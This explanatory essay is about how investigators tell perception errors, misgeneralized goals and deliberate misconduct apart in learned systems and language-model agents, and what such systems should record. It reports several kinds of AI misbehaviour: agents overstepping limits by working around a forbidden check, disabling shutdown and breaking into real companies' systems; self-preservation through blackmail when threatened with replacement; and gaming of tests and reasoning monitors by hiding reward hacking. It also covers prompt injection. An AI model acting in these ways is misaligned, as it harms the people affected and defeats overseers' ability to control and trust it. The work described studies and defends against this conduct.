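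*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test of intention that also relies on changing the situation. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent acts the same when the coin is guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places acts differently, so it passes. But the test assumes that the agent and the observer represent the environment in the same way, so, like inverse reinforcement learning, it would misjudge an agent that sought coins but could not detect them.

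### What the networks represent

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the coin inside a CoinRun agent. They trained a helper to decide, at each step, whether to let the agent act or hand control to an expert that had learned to collect displaced coins. One version of the helper received the screen image, and the other received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer, where any information about the coin would be available for choosing a move.

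The helper that received the screen as input called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received the agent's internal activity called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It tended to call near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent did not represent the coin at all.

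The evidence is good but not conclusive. Asking for help near ledges worked very well, so the second helper had little to gain from detecting a faint trace of the coin. Earlier layers might also have contained information about the coin that was lost by the second-to-last layer. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than one that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had a small influence on the agent.

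If Trinh and colleagues are right, the agent neither sought the coin nor recognised it. Its estimate of the scene was incomplete, which is a perception error by definition, but calling that error the cause would be misleading. Training kept information that helped the agent earn reward, and the coin's position did not help because going right always worked. The training levels therefore produced both the gap in the agent's perception and its wrong goal. Adding a coin detector would not change the agent's behaviour until further training taught it to use the detector.

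In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reached a different result with another of Langosco and colleagues' agents. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. Mini's group tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the top-right corner and cheese placed elsewhere. It went to the cheese in about 71 per cent of them, so it had not just learned to go to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it, which suggests that the agent was more likely to pursue cheese it saw nearby.

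The researchers examined 128 channels halfway through the network. Each channel is a grid of values corresponding to positions in the maze, and 11 of them tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influenced the agent's choices, mostly through the information they carried about the cheese's location.

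Changing a single value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a place with no cheese, but the agent tended to ignore false cheese far from its usual route, much as it ignored real cheese there. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

The network represented where the cheese was and used that information, but in some mazes the corner had a stronger influence on where the agent went. A failure to perceive the cheese is therefore a poor explanation for the agent's runs to the corner. A single such run could have given the false impression that the corner was the agent's only goal.

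These experiments are more convincing than a picture of which pixels influenced a network's output, because altering the network's activity and watching the agent tests directly whether the information affects its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made such pictures for the critic and could conclude only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin.

Later work has tried to make the policy itself readable. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the agent's policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about its surroundings. In training, the agent had to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner, past lava that never moved. People could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, even before they tested it with the goal elsewhere. After training with random positions, the agent solved the new layouts and its tree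 was still readable. Such a tree is similar to the list of criteria the British board could read in the Tornado case, although a tree that steers a car from camera images would probably be far too large to follow.

Developers could train a controller to report what it believes, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why this can fail in the same way as training in CoinRun. Their framework represents an agent's model of the world separately from the utility it pursues, which is the separation an investigator needs. If developers reward an agent for correct answers about things they can check, it may learn to report its beliefs or to give whatever answers its evaluators would accept. Both behaviours earn full reward in training, but they differ on questions the evaluators cannot check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training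 based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still produce an honest agent, but an investigator would need other evidence that the controller's reports were honest.

### How many contrary examples training needs

Displacing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but that figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied *distinguishing* levels, where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward. As an invented example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and an agent always runs to the corner. It scores 0 in those mazes and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01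 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall, which is 0.01 in this example.

Their alternative is to train against the agent's worst levels, measured by *regret*:

regret = best possible score in a level − the agent's score in that level

The corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the rest. An adversary that picks levels to maximize regret will keep picking the mazes where the cheese has moved, until the agent learns to go to the cheese. *Minimax regret* training aims for the agent with the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to this ideal will score nearly as high as possible in deployment, whatever mix of the available levels it meets.

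They tested both approaches in three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so collecting them was a good proxy for opening chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100 per cent. Standard training produced misgeneralized goals until the share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and key games and about 1 per cent in the dish game.

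Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version worked when these made up 1 per cent of the training levels. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share above zero, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available outside a simple game. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results, it did worse than standard training in the key game. The agent seldom did well in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible score there. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, which designers may have thought about least.

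Given these results, an investigator who finds a few diving friendly aircraft among thousands of the battery controller's training scenes cannot rule out a misgeneralized goal, because ignoring those aircraft might have barely affected the controller's performance in training.

The training levels had left the intended goal ambiguous, and Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company developing a proprietary remedy, tried to remove that ambiguity after training. Their software examined unrewarded images from levels with displaced coins and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person chose the first, and further training then raised the share of coins collected from 59.13 to 71.70 per cent.

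### Training on two goals in turn

Developers often train a system in several stages, and the system may keep goals from each stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the stages combine. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They first trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained copies of these on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents. Each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair.

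Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and predicting choices from the difference:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs of objects correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs. This is some of the best support for describing agents as having goals, because a short list of scores predicts behaviour in situations not used to fit them.

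Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. Agents stayed attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and less attracted to the second goal's new feature than they would otherwise have been. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also used a larger set of 298 agents, some trained with distracting objects in the maze, to build a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history.

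An investigator who has only the record of the last stage of a controller's training could therefore miss where its goal came from. In the study, training on one feature sometimes changed how attractive another was, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. An agent that pursues an unfamiliar shape may value that shape, or may not distinguish it well from the one it learned to seek. The study does not settle which explanation is right, and only tests of what the network represents could do so.

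### Whether it has caused a real incident

No public investigation appears to have shown that goal misgeneralization caused a real-world incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate the problem. *strongest real world examples supporting ai risk claims*, an online request for real cases, notes that almost all the collected examples come from demonstrations or toy environments.

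The NTSB's record does not support treating the Tempe crash as a case of a learned controller pursuing the wrong goal. The car was following rules that Uber's developers had designed, and the investigation did not identify a learned goal. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless include the crash among their examples of systems that learned a proxy because their training data did not distinguish it from the intended goal.

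METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more promising source. It lists 44 cases in which software agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, including 24 from public sources, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. But METR grades the cases by how far the agent overstepped and how much it deceived, not by cause. A misgeneralized goal or a reward that favoured the behaviour might have caused some of them, but the public descriptions often contain too little detail to tell.

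To establish goal misgeneralization, an investigator would have to show that the original reward discouraged the harmful act, and that pursuing a proxy goal earned nearly the same reward in training. They would then have to show that the system competently pursues the proxy in new tests where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. They would also need evidence from inside the network to rule out a consistent perception error. The game researchers could gather all this because they had the reward function, the training levels and the network, and could run thousands of tests. After a real incident, usually only the developer can do the same.

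## Whether a language-model agent was confused or knew better

A language-model agent reads text, writes out its reasoning and issues commands to software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Unlike the agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze, it can give reasons for its actions, and investigators can change the evidence it sees by editing a file. Both help investigators decide whether an agent misunderstood or disobeyed when it deleted records, evaded a shutdown or took a forbidden shortcut.

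### Misreading a file or an instruction

A language-model agent that misreads text makes the same kind of error as a system that misclassifies an object on radar. In one test, Anthropic planted false, defamatory material about itself in the web search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online post about investigating such cases, Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the planted material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text an agent will read. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore such attacks.

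The air-defence battery's designers fixed its objective before it detected any aircraft, but a language-model agent receives much of its objective as text while it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" a folder, meaning tidy it, and the agent deletes everything inside. The agent competently pursued the wrong goal because it made a perception error about the user's wishes, which are part of the situation it has to estimate. The objective was also misspecified, because the user's request was ambiguous.

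*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) sorts the causes of such incidents into three groups. *System factors* come from development and include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* arise in the particular task, such as conflicting instructions, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, and they are the last of the three to occur before the harm. The table lists the four kinds of cognitive error, using the paper's example of an agent that adds Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application.

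| Cognitive error | Payment example | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Overlooks part of the existing code and plans a duplicate | Perception error |
| Understanding | Does not realise that subscriptions need recurring billing | Perception error |
| Decision-making | Builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one | Capability failure or wrong goal |
| Action execution | Leaves out error handling | Capability failure |

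Decision-making is the least useful category for attribution because it groups misreading what the user wanted with a different kind of error, ranking goals wrongly. The causes of a bad goal are listed under system factors instead. Feedback that rewards an undesirable proxy corresponds to a misspecified objective, and training that fails to instil the intended goal robustly corresponds to goal misgeneralization. An investigator therefore has to record both the agent's error and the development choice behind it.

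Even a complete record of what a language-model agent did may not show whether it was confused or knew better. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues write that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Better recognition of hidden commands would help only in the first case.

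### Mistakes and misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the agent did not realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the agent knowingly violated the user's intent. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive controls.

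This distinction differs from the one between perception errors and bad objectives, because finding that an agent made a mistake rules out knowing disobedience but not a bad goal. The CoinRun agent could not have known that anyone wanted it to get the coin, so its failure was a mistake by this definition, even though its goal was wrong. An agent might also knowingly break an instruction because its developers rewarded finished tasks more than obedience, which would be misalignment caused by a misspecified objective.

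It is also unclear what it means for a language model to know something. The post credits Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, with most of its discussion of this problem. A model may have a belief at one word of its text and not at another, or one circuit may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The post treats a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On this view, "the agent knew" is a claim about how the agent would act in other situations, which investigators can test.

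### How model forensics works

*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper that the post accompanies, sets out a two-step protocol for such tests. The post calls this kind of work *model forensics*. Investigators first read the agent's written reasoning, preferably from many runs, and list the motives that might explain the act. They then change the prompt, the files or the tools and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as they would expect under each motive. Nobody can look up the true motive afterwards, so the researchers use agreement between independent experiments as their standard of evidence. They practised on six simulated tasks in which models did something concerning even though the prompt did not push them towards it.

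One of these tasks involved Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. The researchers told Kimi to add an automatic type check to a software library, add a small marker file and commit the file (save it to the project's history). The check looks for values of the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all or work around the check, although the prompt forbade workarounds. It used a workaround in 13 per cent of runs.

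Kimi's written reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested two explanations for the workarounds. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If Kimi instead believed that it was not supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

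Together, the two results make it unlikely that Kimi misread the instruction. They do not establish that Kimi knew, when it took the shortcut, that the user would object, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still not use that answer when it acts.

The researchers therefore tested for concealment. They let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would expose it. An agent that knew it had done wrong should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing every error, but Kimi did not.

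The investigators concluded that Kimi was avoiding work and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They did not conclude that Kimi was innocent, because it might have recognised the test, found the choice of review confusing, or known that it was cheating but been unwilling to hide it. A negative result is stronger evidence of innocence if the test was likely to catch a guilty agent. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent knew it was cheating, and an agent that did not know would never favour the narrow review. A negative result lowers that chance to about 3 per cent if the test exposes 95 per cent of agents that knew, but only to 25 per cent if it exposes half of them.

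*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which three Claude models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. None did, although two often refused the work. But the models could reliably tell such tests from ordinary use when asked to, so the result doesn't rule out that they behave well only when they recognise a test.

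### What a change after a prompt edit proves

Two well-known cases of apparent self-preservation look different after small edits to the prompt. In the first, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The models stopped resisting when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority.

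The second case comes from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment. Anthropic gave models harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email, then threatened to replace them. Models from every developer tested resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail in at least some runs. Hopman and colleagues later removed one instruction, which told the model to consider how its situation affected its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

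Removing the instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent, which shows that most of the blackmail would not have happened without it. The drop is much weaker evidence that the model was confused, because nothing in the instruction implies that blackmail is allowed. The instruction directs the model's attention to its goals and the threat to them, and a model that blackmails someone after such a reminder has a worrying disposition. The instruction also can't explain the blackmail that continued after it was removed. Anthropic found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to misbehave in these scenarios, which is hard to blame on unclear wording. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

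Confusion is a better explanation of the shutdown case, because the edit resolved a real conflict between two instructions. But a model that understood both instructions and gave more weight to finishing its work might also have complied once the prompt became more forceful. Investigators could tell these explanations apart by using the third-person question from the Kimi study with the original prompt. If the model consistently answered that the shutdown instruction had priority, it had not misunderstood.

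Some edits add a second influence besides the one being tested. In another task, the researchers told Kimi to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt instead. It stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this, and they attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. The note may well have worked as a reminder, but it also put a statement on record, and an agent that knew it was cheating might have stopped for that reason. Asking for the same note in a file that the agent believes nobody reads would help separate the two effects.

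The post also warns that an edit may remove only part of the influence it targets, and that two influences may each be enough to produce the behaviour. In the second case, investigators have to remove both together, as in the replay of the car with two faults.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes edits on a much larger scale, with more than 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated settings. The researchers randomly switched 12 features of each setting on or off. They classed six as strategic, meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. Examples are a threat to the agent's continued operation and a conflict between its goals and those of its operators. The other six included the date of the scenario and an explicit instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

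On average, strategic features explained about half of the changes in how often models took unsanctioned actions. AISI acknowledges that this even split is somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of features would have changed it. A goal conflict multiplied the odds of an unsanctioned action by roughly 1.5. AISI concludes that earlier one-off cases were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations. It cannot tell why goal conflict has this effect. Models might be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict might just make the chance to misbehave more noticeable. Still, it would be surprising for models' behaviour to respond so regularly to incentives if they were only confused by unclear instructions.

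### Accepting confusion too readily

"The model was confused" is a convenient finding for a developer, since it calls for a clearer prompt instead of a new model, but it can be applied too broadly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, but not all of them involve a misunderstanding. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it gave too much weight to finishing the user's task relative to the risks. Some Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then deliberately took it.

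The best evidence for this objection is Anthropic's revised account of three incidents it disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as simulated in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that it should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

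Anthropic reran the models from points within the incidents, after editing the evidence available to them:

| Model | View of the target in its written reasoning | Result of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Continued despite clearer signs that the target was real; stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it realised the target was real and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |
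| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised it |

Opus 4.7's attack is the closest to an ordinary mistake. The model identified the target correctly but wrongly assumed that it had permission, partly because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Better information about permission changed its behaviour. Anthropic still calls the attack reckless, because the model almost never questioned whether it had permission.

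Mythos 5's conduct is the hardest to excuse. It published a malicious software package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies had not read the false assurance that there was no internet access, which had given Mythos 5 a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But the assurance does not explain why Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

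Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The result is a perception error by definition, but better perception would not fix it, because the model could already read the same evidence correctly when no task depended on the answer. Such a case does not clearly fit the definition of either mistake or misalignment. The US Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain against all the information available to him, and that standard fits this case better than a test of what the model knew.

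Even if the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the attack would have been reasonable only if it was nearly certain. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking a real company is 99 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise. By the threshold formula, the model should then stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds 1 per cent. At several points, Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work either way. This suggests that its estimate of whether the target was real had very little effect on its actions, and so the fault lay mostly in what it was willing to risk.

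Defenders of the confusion hypothesis can argue that it has usually been right. The post reports that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have largely found benign explanations. It adds that sensational claims about AI make later, genuine cases less credible. Anthropic's reversal also supports the two-step protocol, since the first account relied on reading the models' reasoning, which is only the first step, and reruns with edited evidence helped to correct it. These points justify testing for confusion, but not assuming it when the tests are missing or inconclusive.

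### Written reasoning as evidence

The Mythos 5 incident shows that an agent's stated belief can mislead both people and software. Anthropic later tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

The absence of a statement can also mislead. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google examined the effect on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

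Over the same period, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was disappearing. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from view, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. The trend agrees with earlier research by Baker and colleagues, which Ezell's group cites, in which models penalized for reasoning about reward hacking learned to hide it.

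This kind of training biases an investigation towards a finding of "mistake", because a shortcut looks deliberate when it is discussed in the model's reasoning and looks like an oversight when it isn't. Before treating a lack of discussion as a sign of ignorance, an investigator therefore needs to know whether training ever put pressure on the model's reasoning.

Models also differ in how much they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most control of any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Other models may do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

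A model's written reasoning can be valuable even when it is unreliable, because investigators use it mainly to decide what to test. The post argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace written reasoning, since someone has to think of the right question first. An investigator who had only such a tool to examine Claude Opus 4.5's invented search results might have asked whether the model was protecting Anthropic and never thought to ask whether it believed it was under attack.

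## What a system must record

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But the ship's computers had recorded radar data on magnetic tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off until a missile hit it at 13,500 feet.

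Without the tapes, investigators would have had to choose between witnesses. Three colleagues supported the operator who kept reporting a descent, while the crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered a climb. One man on the Vincennes firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The recorded data also helped explain why the crew thought the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner had answered the ship's IFF only with a code that civilian aircraft use, but an operator reported a military code. His readout picked up replies from one area, which he had to move by hand. The analysis indicated that he had left it near the Iranian airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have appeared to come from the airliner.

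### What the tapes left open

Investigators could not extract data from the ship's display system, so they could not establish what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles. They also never fully explained the false reports of a descent. The operator may have misread his screen, or he may have called out the aircraft's shrinking distance, which others mistook for altitude. On advice from Navy medical specialists, the investigators suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

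The tapes could not show how much the false reports mattered either. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and the captain would have had to treat any possibly hostile aircraft the same way. The perception error may have been a but-for cause if Crist was right, but if Crowe was, the engagement rule would probably have led the captain to fire even if he had known the correct altitude. Readers cannot check either view against the rules of engagement, because the US Department of Defense removed most of them from the public version.

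### A record for each question

An autonomous system has no crew to interview, so its records have to replace the witnesses as well as the tapes.

| Question for the investigator | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What could the system have detected? | Sensor data and the health of each sensor |
| What did it conclude, and how firmly? | Probability of every class, including those it rejected |
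| When did its estimate change? | History of each track |
| What turned the estimate into an action? | Threshold and rule version in force |
| What else could it have done? | Scores of all the actions it considered |
| What did people contribute? | Operator inputs and the contents of the operator's screen |
| Can engineers rerun the incident? | Software version and random seed |

A system must record sensor health because a broken receiver and an aircraft that does not reply produce the same data. A record of the Gettysburg's IFF replies would mislead an investigator who did not also have a record of its IFF faults.

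If a log keeps only the most probable class, investigators may be unable to tell whether the classifier or the firing rule was at fault. In a hypothetical case, a battery labels a friendly aircraft a missile, giving a probability of 0.51 to missile and 0.49 to aircraft. If the radar evidence supported those odds, the estimate was sound, and the fault is in a rule that fires whenever a missile is the more likely class. If the battery had put the probability of a missile at 0.98 on the same evidence, the classifier would be at fault.

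The scores of rejected actions also help. A robotaxi that pulls over after a collision may have scored staying still lower than pulling over, or it may never have evaluated staying still. Engineers would correct the first problem by changing the scoring and the second by adding staying still as an option.

The log should include the threshold the software was using, which may differ from the one in the manual. Patriot crews could enter missile criteria by hand, so two batteries with the same software version could apply different rules.

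All of these records need a common clock. The altitude of 7,800 feet was a correct reading that a witness attached to the wrong moment. A computer log would contain the same error if its radar data and operator inputs were misaligned by half a minute. Recording the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, also brings a replay closer to the original, although it does not reproduce delays between processors.

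### Records for learned systems

A trained controller may have no threshold to log, so investigators have to work out its objective by testing. Developers therefore need to keep saved versions of the model, a record of the training conditions and the code that calculated the reward.

Investigators need the reward code and the training conditions to check for a proxy goal. They can run new tests on the saved model, and versions from earlier in training may show when the system acquired a preference.

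Saving the model also reduces what the system has to record while running, because engineers who have the model and its exact raw inputs can recompute the network's internal activity afterwards. The system must still record those inputs. A modular car's log of objects and predicted paths is useful even without the camera images, but engineers can learn very little from an end-to-end network's log of steering commands if they don't have the images.

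*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends a change log for each new version of a model, covering its training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding code. Its example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem together. An investigator with a record of only the most recent change could easily have missed this.

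### Records for software agents

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets the minimum record for language-model agents as the full message history and snapshots of the file system. The snapshots are necessary because agents change their environment. If an agent deletes a file at its tenth step, investigators cannot rerun the ninth step from the folder as the agent left it.

A replay may still fail if the agent used a live service, such as a website that has since changed. The post suggests that a language model could simulate the service's replies. This might be enough to test a motive, but a simulated reply could add or omit a clue. Recorded tool results avoid that problem for every step the agent took in the incident, but they do not help once a rerun diverges and the agent requests something new.

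*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also calls for separate logs from the software around the model. That software can cut an error message before the model receives it. The model would then not have overlooked the error, but its own log would show only that it continued as if no error had occurred.

The same paper recommends that developers record the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They should also record how the agent gained access, to distinguish an agent that spent money with credentials its user provided from one that created its own account. Some of this information is not in the agent's activity log. For example, browser screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

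The log should include the model's written reasoning too, although it can omit or misstate what drove an action.

### How much to keep

Records of decisions take up far less space than records of what the sensors detected. In an invented example, a battery writes 2 kilobytes of estimates, scores and settings ten times a second. Over an eight-hour shift, that comes to:

2 kilobytes × 10 × 28,800 seconds = 576 megabytes

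The system's raw sensor data arrives at 1 gigabyte a second, so 30 seconds takes up 30 gigabytes and an eight-hour shift would take up 28.8 terabytes. A year of daily decision logs would need about 210 gigabytes, as much as seven 30-second recordings. The system can therefore keep every decision but only a small part of the raw data.

The usual solution is *event-triggered retention*. The system continually overwrites its last 30 seconds of raw data and saves them only when an event such as a collision or hard braking triggers it. This works well for a crash with a recent cause. It would miss a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anything, unless the designers had added a trigger for that. It would also miss faults that began earlier, such as the IFF failures in the week before the Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets.

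Triggers can fail as well. If the software has to recognise a collision before it saves the data, a perception error could cause both the harm and the loss of the evidence. In a paper summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months, and that a truck's last stop is an unreliable sign of a crash. They wanted the rules to rely on a detected collision, with either an optional trigger from the restraint system or a new independent one.

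Even a perfect trigger would leave out the ordinary encounters that investigators need to measure a battery's false-alarm rate. The continuous decision log fills most of this gap. Also saving raw data at random times, perhaps once a day, would let engineers check whether the log's estimates were accurate when nothing went wrong.

### What the rules require

The event data recorder, the most familiar vehicle recorder, stores information such as speed, braking and airbag deployment around the time of a crash. The UN regulation on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. It requires only data that the vehicle's sensors or systems can provide.

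UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed within a lane. The recorder it requires logs events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a time and can be matched to a software version. An investigator can learn from these entries who was in control, but not what the car had detected.

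In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that recorders for such systems are meant to establish whether the automation was in control and, after a trigger, to store detailed data so that regulators can compare the car's behaviour with what they expected.

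In February 2026, the negotiators approved definitions for recording detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a correction to the draft, proposed in April, would require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. That window would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations directly, but its representative said in January that it intended to publish a parallel global version for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

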